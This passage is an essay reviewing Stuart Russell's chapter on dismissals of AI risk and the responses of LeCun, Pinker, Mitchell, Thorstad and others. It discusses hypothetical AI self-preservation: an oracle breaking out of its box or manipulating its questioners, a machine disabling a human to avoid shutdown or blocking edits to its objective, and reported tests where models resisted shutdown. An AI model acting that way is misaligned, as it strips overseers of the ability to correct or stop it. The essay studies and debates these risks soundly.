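The next quick fix is to seal the machine in a box. An "Oracle AI" could read anything but only answer questions, perhaps only with yes or no. Russell points out that a machine that aims to answer accurately and quickly has a reason to break out and get more computing power, or to control the questioners so that they ask only easy questions (p. 162). He adds that nobody has yet built a firewall that keeps out ordinary human hackers. Still, he takes this proposal more seriously than the other quick fixes. He thinks some of the problems might be solvable if the oracle could only draw conclusions that its information provably supports. In his 2018 answer, he said he would have developers build oracles as a stopgap instead of general-purpose agents. He reasoned that they might agree because oracles would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that oracles would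 almost certainly be easier to control. Developers have since built agents instead.

David Kenny of IBM told the US Congress that AI systems exist to "augment human intelligence, not replace workers". Russell says (p. 163) that a cynic might call such talk of human–machine teams a public relations ploy to sugarcoat job cuts. He grants that it moves the discussion forward "a few inches", because a team fails unless its members share objectives. But this requirement only restates the problem of giving machines the right objectives.

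Ray Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines and expects human thinking to be mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or 2040s. Elon Musk sees merging as a defence against becoming something "like a house cat". Russell says scientists understand almost nothing about how the brain carries out higher thought, but concedes that they may not need to, since the brain learns by itself to use a cochlear implant or a robot arm (pp. 164–165). He objects that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. This objection is a reason to look for a better plan, but it doesn't show that merging would fail.

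### Leaving out human goals

Russell gives the most space to the idea that AI is harmless unless somebody gives it human drives (pp. 165–169). Yann LeCun shares this view and saw no reason why anyone would do so. Steven Pinker complained that tales of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asked why nobody imagines AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Russell answers that the machine's gender and emotions make no difference, because it will protect itself and gather resources as a means to whatever objective it has.

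In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made a biological case for the sceptical view. They argued that humans associate intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to rise in a social hierarchy. Other clever animals are different: female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. AI has no survival instinct, they wrote, because it never went through natural selection, and intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do".

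This is a good reply to the films their title refers to, but it doesn't address the calculation about the off switch, which involves no instinct. Russell made this point when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell reduced his coffee example to a toy problem in which the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

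LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to leave out safeguards. Why, he asked, would anyone build a car without brakes? He suggested several kinds of brake:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to resist shutdown.
- Designers can put safeguards into the objective, and add more when something goes wrong.
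- People can physically attack the machine.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time.

Zador added that a robot would be taking a risk if it killed people so that it could fetch coffee, because people might retaliate or build robots to defend themselves. Russell called the idea of armed protector robots "frankly terrifying".

Zador's point about risk is sound. Pressing the button in Russell's toy problem has no downside for the machine, so even a tiny chance of interference is enough reason to press it. The example proves that a machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but not how often resisting would benefit a machine in the real world. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, criticised both sides on this ground, saying they should have debated how likely it is that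 seeking power is a machine's best plan, or that a machine learns to seek it.

LeCun's coffee point holds for tasks that end, but not for an endless task such as calculating the digits of pi. His most important claim is that people can change a bad objective, as Facebook did when it stopped optimising for clicks. Near the end of the exchange, he suggested that he and Russell disagreed only about the risk of building powerful systems whose bad objectives are "(somehow) un-modifiable". The off-switch argument explains how an objective could become un-modifiable. A machine that optimises its current objective will do worse at it if someone replaces that objective, so it has the same reason to prevent editing as to prevent shutdown.

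Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the debate, thought the disagreement was about how much risk people would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can fix the objectives, while Russell was not, because the remaining risk was existential.

### Would a clever machine know better?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies (p. 168) that the program may understand those problems perfectly well, but if its objective leaves them out, they "are none of its concern."

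This answer rests on the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example (p. 167) of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by seventeen just because it becomes a better driver. He traces the idea to David Hume, who argued that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. A machine can't learn from a chessboard that it should aim for checkmate, because the same board and pieces are also used for suicide chess. The thesis means we can't count on a machine to find the right goals simply by being intelligent. But it leaves open which combinations of intelligence and goals engineers are likely to produce, so it can't show that a dangerous one is probable.

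*We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's reply to the book, focuses on this gap. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. Mitchell argued that such a machine combines qualities that don't occur together. In her view, human intelligence is tightly integrated, and emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest of it. A machine with general intelligence would develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society, and "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how it pursued them. She also doubted that it would keep a computer's speed and precision, citing Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast.

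Mitchell's argument is better than Brooks's because she gives a reason why good sense might come with general ability. But she wrote that she couldn't prove it, and she conflates common sense with values. A person can have the common sense to understand what others want without caring about it, as successful swindlers do. She also expected general intelligence to take "many decades, if not centuries", which now looks much too long.

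Russell found a useful clue in what Brooks and Pinker said (p. 169). It does seem stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky and ignore everyone's obvious displeasure. He thinks this seems stupid because humans care about what other people want and realise they don't fully know what that is, and he wants designers to build both features into machines.

### One goal or many

When Pinker debated Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, he said it was fallacious to think that an intelligent system must protect itself. His iPhone doesn't resist when he lets its battery run down, and a bee dies when it stings in defence of its colony. Neither example refutes Russell's claim, which is about machines that plan and are more likely to reach their objective if they survive. The phone makes no plans, and the bee's death serves its colony.

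Pinker also objected that stories about a machine with one crude goal are self-refuting, since even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He said a machine that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent!" Russell accused him of "putting up one straw man after another" and said Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pinker answered that he had taken another story, in which a machine gives people tumours to test cancer cures, from Russell's own book. He later said the straw man was the absurd AI project that Russell was warning researchers against.

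Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". A machine with many goals still has to trade them off, so it ends up with a single ranking of possible futures. Even if designers included a thousand considerations, they would probably leave out a million more. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people value, for example, because nobody is proposing to change it. Russell said that if Pinker thought it was easy to specify the right objective, he should write it out in his next paper.

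Russell is right that adding goals doesn't protect anything still missing from the list. But his examples don't show how bad the omissions would be after a serious attempt to list them all, and he agreed that adding more to the objective reduces the risk. Pinker also suggested building tools for specific problems instead of a machine that ranks all possible futures, which resembles Russell's own stopgap.

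In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) develops a more careful version of Pinker's objection. If a machine has several goals, showing that survival helps with one of them doesn't show that it helps with the whole set, which may include respect for human preferences. Many goals would also be badly set back by a catastrophe that destroyed humanity. To conclude that a machine would resist shutdown even then, Russell's side needs further premises about the machine's goals and their weights. Russell can supply such a premise for machines whose designers left out something important, but he has to argue that designers would do this and that the omission would be serious enough.

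### What language models change

Russell describes a robot whose owner sends it for coffee from a petrol station in the desert. The station has none, so the robot travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup (p. 204). The story shows what goes wrong when a machine takes an instruction literally. The language models of 2025 and 2026 seldom misunderstand people this badly. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually grasp what a person meant as well as what they said. Nobody had to write out a complete list of human values first. To that extent, Pinker and Mitchell were right to expect common sense to come with general ability.

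But as Russell told Brooks, understanding what people want does not guarantee that a model will do it. In tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models resisted shutdown, occasionally even against explicit instructions, though clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since a model that resists when little is at stake might not do so when its actions would destroy humanity.

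A model can also understand human intentions well without having the uncertainty that Russell wants. It can correctly predict what its user would say and still treat its own task as settled. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that AI systems treat their goals as settled by default, though it acknowledges rival views. If that is right, developers will have to give these systems a reason to defer, whether by Russell's method or another.

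## Are the dismissals tribal? Russell's diagnosis and its reception

In *The Not-So-Great AI Debate*, Russell also speculates about why intelligent people dismiss AI risk. A perceived threat to someone's "lifelong vocation", he writes, can lead a usually thoughtful person to say things they might later want to retract (p. 146). AI researchers also naturally want to be rid of the gorilla problem, which disappears if human-level AI is impossible (pp. 149–150). Both would be motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true and find arguments afterwards. He also suggests tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" when AI seems to be under attack.

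He offers all this as a guess. "I suspect there are two reasons," he writes of the AI100 panel, and he qualifies his claim that tribalism is behind the Luddism charge with "I think" (p. 154). He cites no psychological research, and his pages on tribalism have no endnotes.

Russell faults both camps (pp. 159–160). The pro-technology side denies or conceals risks and calls its opponents Luddites, while the anti-technology side insists that the risks cannot be overcome. Each side treats members who concede anything as traitors, whether they are engineers who are too honest about a fault or campaigners who discuss how to fix it. That leaves the most extreme people to speak for each side. Russell thinks the pressure on engineers is especially harmful, because most of the people who could solve the problem are on the pro-technology side.

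### Nuclear power, GMOs and fossil fuels

Russell writes that nuclear power, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and fossil fuels all "succumbed to tribalism". In 2016 he met advisers to the British prime minister, David Cameron. They believed that the quarrel over GMOs had led Europe to regulate too early and too strictly, and they didn't want the same to happen to AI. Russell thought their concern had some validity. He argues that splitting into pro-AI and anti-AI camps would damage the field, and that a physicist who worries about a badly designed reactor isn't "anti-physics".

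But the advisers were afraid of too much regulation, so the story fits Steven Pinker's view of these technologies better than Russell's. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, Russell said Chernobyl had "literally decimated" the nuclear industry, and that the world lost the benefits because it paid too little attention to the risks. Pinker blamed irrational fear for the loss. He said that Three Mile Island killed nobody, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed fewer people than fossil fuels kill every day. He added that worst-case fears had kept GMOs from improving nutrition and reducing the use of water and pesticides.

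The historical record gives both Russell and Pinker some support. By 1983 Soviet engineers knew that inserting the control rods in a reactor of Chernobyl's type could briefly raise its power, but nobody properly warned the operators. The owner of the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit it, but still hadn't raised its defences when a huge one struck in 2011. These cases fit Russell's account of concealed and neglected risks. But coal, which was often used instead of nuclear power, kills far more people per unit of electricity, as Pinker's argument requires.

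Russell's figure for the damage is doubtful. He writes, without giving a source, that since 1990 the world has commissioned nuclear plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl (p. 157). Countries connected roughly 25 reactors a year to their grids in the early 1980s and about five a year from 1990 to 2018, which is closer to a fifth. Much of the decline also started before Chernobyl. Construction starts peaked in the mid-1970s, and American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected.

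The case of GMOs supports Pinker more clearly. European governments blocked new genetically modified crops for several years around 2000, although there had been no accident like Chernobyl. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that these crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

Fossil fuels are Russell's best example of people ignoring a warning. Borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he told Pinker to think of the industry as an algorithm that maximises profit and has "outwitted" the rest of the human race, even though people pointed out the danger a century ago. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Both explanations count against Russell's claim that a technology with neglected risks will bring no benefits, because the buyers and sellers of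 fossil fuels benefited for decades while much of the harm fell on others.

### Motives and arguments

A bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Russell mostly respects this, since his refutations would be just as strong without his remarks about motives. He also guessed at why serious researchers on the AI100 panel had suddenly declared superhuman AI impossible, but there was little to explain because the panel had barely said so.

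Russell also objects (p. 153) that "we're the experts" is an ad hominem argument, which tries to refute a message by "delegitimizing the messengers". On the next page he attributes the charge of Luddism to tribalism. The two positions are consistent because he doesn't use the motive as a refutation. But readers may still take a researcher less seriously after hearing that he spoke out of threatened pride. Sceptics can question Russell's motives in the same way, since he founded a research centre whose work matters most if he is right about the danger.

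There is a little direct evidence that AI researchers worry about funding. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors with concerns about the field's development and funding. They had reason to worry, since British funding fell sharply after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI's lack of progress in a 1973 report. A researcher who knows this history might distrust all grand predictions about AI, hopeful or fearful, without being tribal.

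### Why experts disagree

Ignorance of AI safety research is a rival explanation to tribalism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that Severin Field emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 responses fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can just turn it off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals.

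Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the link he found is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which may have strengthened the link.

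Field's figures also allow a rough test of Russell's idea about threatened careers. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
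| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

If people dismissed the risk to protect their income, industry staff should be the most dismissive. They were more dismissive than academics on two of the five statements and less so on the other three. The sample included fewer than twenty industry staff, so these differences may be due to chance. The comparison also can't rule out that researchers dismiss the risk because it threatens their life's work, since academics have that at stake too.

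Field also randomly assigned participants one of four texts to read, including Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine". Readers rated it the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts clearly changed people's views. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

Much longer discussions have also changed few minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate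 of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion had a similar result.

Neither Russell's explanation nor Field's fits these sceptics well. Most of them were generalists with no life's work in AI to defend, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.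 The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction.

One result does fit tribalism. In both groups, whether people's peers changed their minds strongly predicted whether they would change their own. This could be loyalty, but it is also sensible to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their minds. The institute mentions motivated reasoning only as a possibility. A commenter on its summary thought the concerned group was more prone to this bias. He wrote that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%.

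People inside AI companies provide another test of Russell's diagnosis. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a December 2025 interview with Russell, the journalist Damian Whitworth notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a 2023 letter calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. A career in AI therefore doesn't force people into denial, though Russell said only that a threatened vocation "can" have this effect.

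### What a sceptic has to show

Russell demands that sceptics explain why superintelligent AI will "necessarily" stay under human control (p. 169), which hardly anyone could prove about a machine that doesn't exist. Yampolskiy thinks developers should bear the burden of proof, as they do with any other product, but he concedes that they can at best show some chance of safe behaviour.

Russell gave a more usable standard in his interview with Whitworth. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That is right if the risk of extinction is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, but nobody can reliably measure that risk.

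By this standard, even the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics should be alarmed. Their 0.12% forecast, spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, is about one chance in 64,000 each year, more than 1,500 times Russell's looser limit. The comparison is rough because their forecast covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Many of the sceptics did consider their own forecasts worryingly high.

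A sceptic can still reject the standard. Pinker argued on the podcast that if the stakes are large enough, this kind of reasoning justifies spending any amount on any imaginable danger, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. His reply shows why AI deserves more attention than an invented danger, but it doesn't establish how small a risk must be before it can be ignored.

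### Reviews, and a longer list

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander calls the chapter the highlight of the book when read as a statement by a leading scientist. He asks whether Russell's scorn goes too far and decides it doesn't. He praises Russell's refutations but quotes the passage on tribalism without discussing it. The version he quotes calls tribalism "the main reason" for AI100's claim, but the book gives it as the second of two reasons.

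The ethicist David Leslie was much more hostile in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), his review for *Nature*. He called the book "a major stride in AI studies" for its emphasis on ethics, but found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and didn't believe that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. For him, the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of AI. His criticism of Russell's theory of intelligence could be correct whether or not AI researchers are tribal. Leslie is also hard to place in Russell's scheme, because he dismisses superintelligence, as the pro-technology camp does, but wants to restrain the people who build AI.

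Press coverage may be another reason for researchers' defensiveness. The review in Physics Today retells an anecdote in which Russell, at a meeting with strict confidentiality rules, guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. Researchers who see such coverage may dismiss the subject because it looks like science fiction.

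Yampolskiy includes this aversion in the most ambitious extension of Russell's list. He sorts 35 named objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He reprints all five of Russell's "instantly regrettable remarks" and adds positions with no obvious place in Russell's scheme. For example, some people accept the risk and welcome the outcome because they think humanity should make way for smarter beings.

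Yampolskiy also goes further than Russell on motives. He compares AI researchers and companies with the tobacco and oil industries, and argues that people whose salaries and reputations depend on AI can't judge its dangers impartially. He cites optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate one's own risks, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. He takes from the risk researcher Seth Baum the idea that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, and the distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose.

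The distinction is useful, but Yampolskiy's categories make it harder to apply. He classes "the majority of AI researchers is not worried" as bias, although it's a factual claim that a survey can check. Russell's catalogue is better here because he sorts dismissals by what they claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters also studied the best writing on AI risk and remained unconvinced, though Yampolskiy thinks this is difficult for a sharp mind to do.

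### From denial to competition

In recent interviews Russell has put more blame on competition between companies. Around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures in 2021, he told Whitworth that his worry about AI was not a "visceral fear". By December 2025 the danger felt "quite a lot closer", and he described a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he didn't name. The man thought the companies were in an arms race that none of them could leave, because a chief executive who slowed down would be replaced. He thought only governments could end it, and he didn't expect them to act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell had made a similar point in the book (pp. 158–159), writing that after Hiroshima nuclear physicists didn't have to persuade anyone of the danger.

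Denial can't explain the behaviour of executives who say openly that their products might be catastrophic. Whitworth reports that Amodei put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. Russell says they continue because investors "are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts". This explanation supplements his older diagnosis of why other people said there was nothing to fear. The evidence for it is similarly thin, since an executive who says that competition leaves him no choice is also excusing himself.

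Russell still disagrees with people on both sides. He told Whitworth that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible without regulation, have no right to risk human extinction without asking everyone else. He also rejected the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, that nobody can make superintelligent AI safe. He even held a view common among sceptics, that language models may have "reached pretty much the plateau". That view looked wrong within a year.

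The two diagnoses call for different remedies. Better arguments might persuade a researcher who denies the danger, but they won't stop an executive who already accepts it and fears being overtaken. Russell now addresses governments more directly. The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* reported him saying in 2023 that anyone who doesn't know how to keep power over more powerful machines should "stop doing the research". Fortune (2026) quoted him in February criticising governments for letting private companies "play Russian roulette" with humanity.
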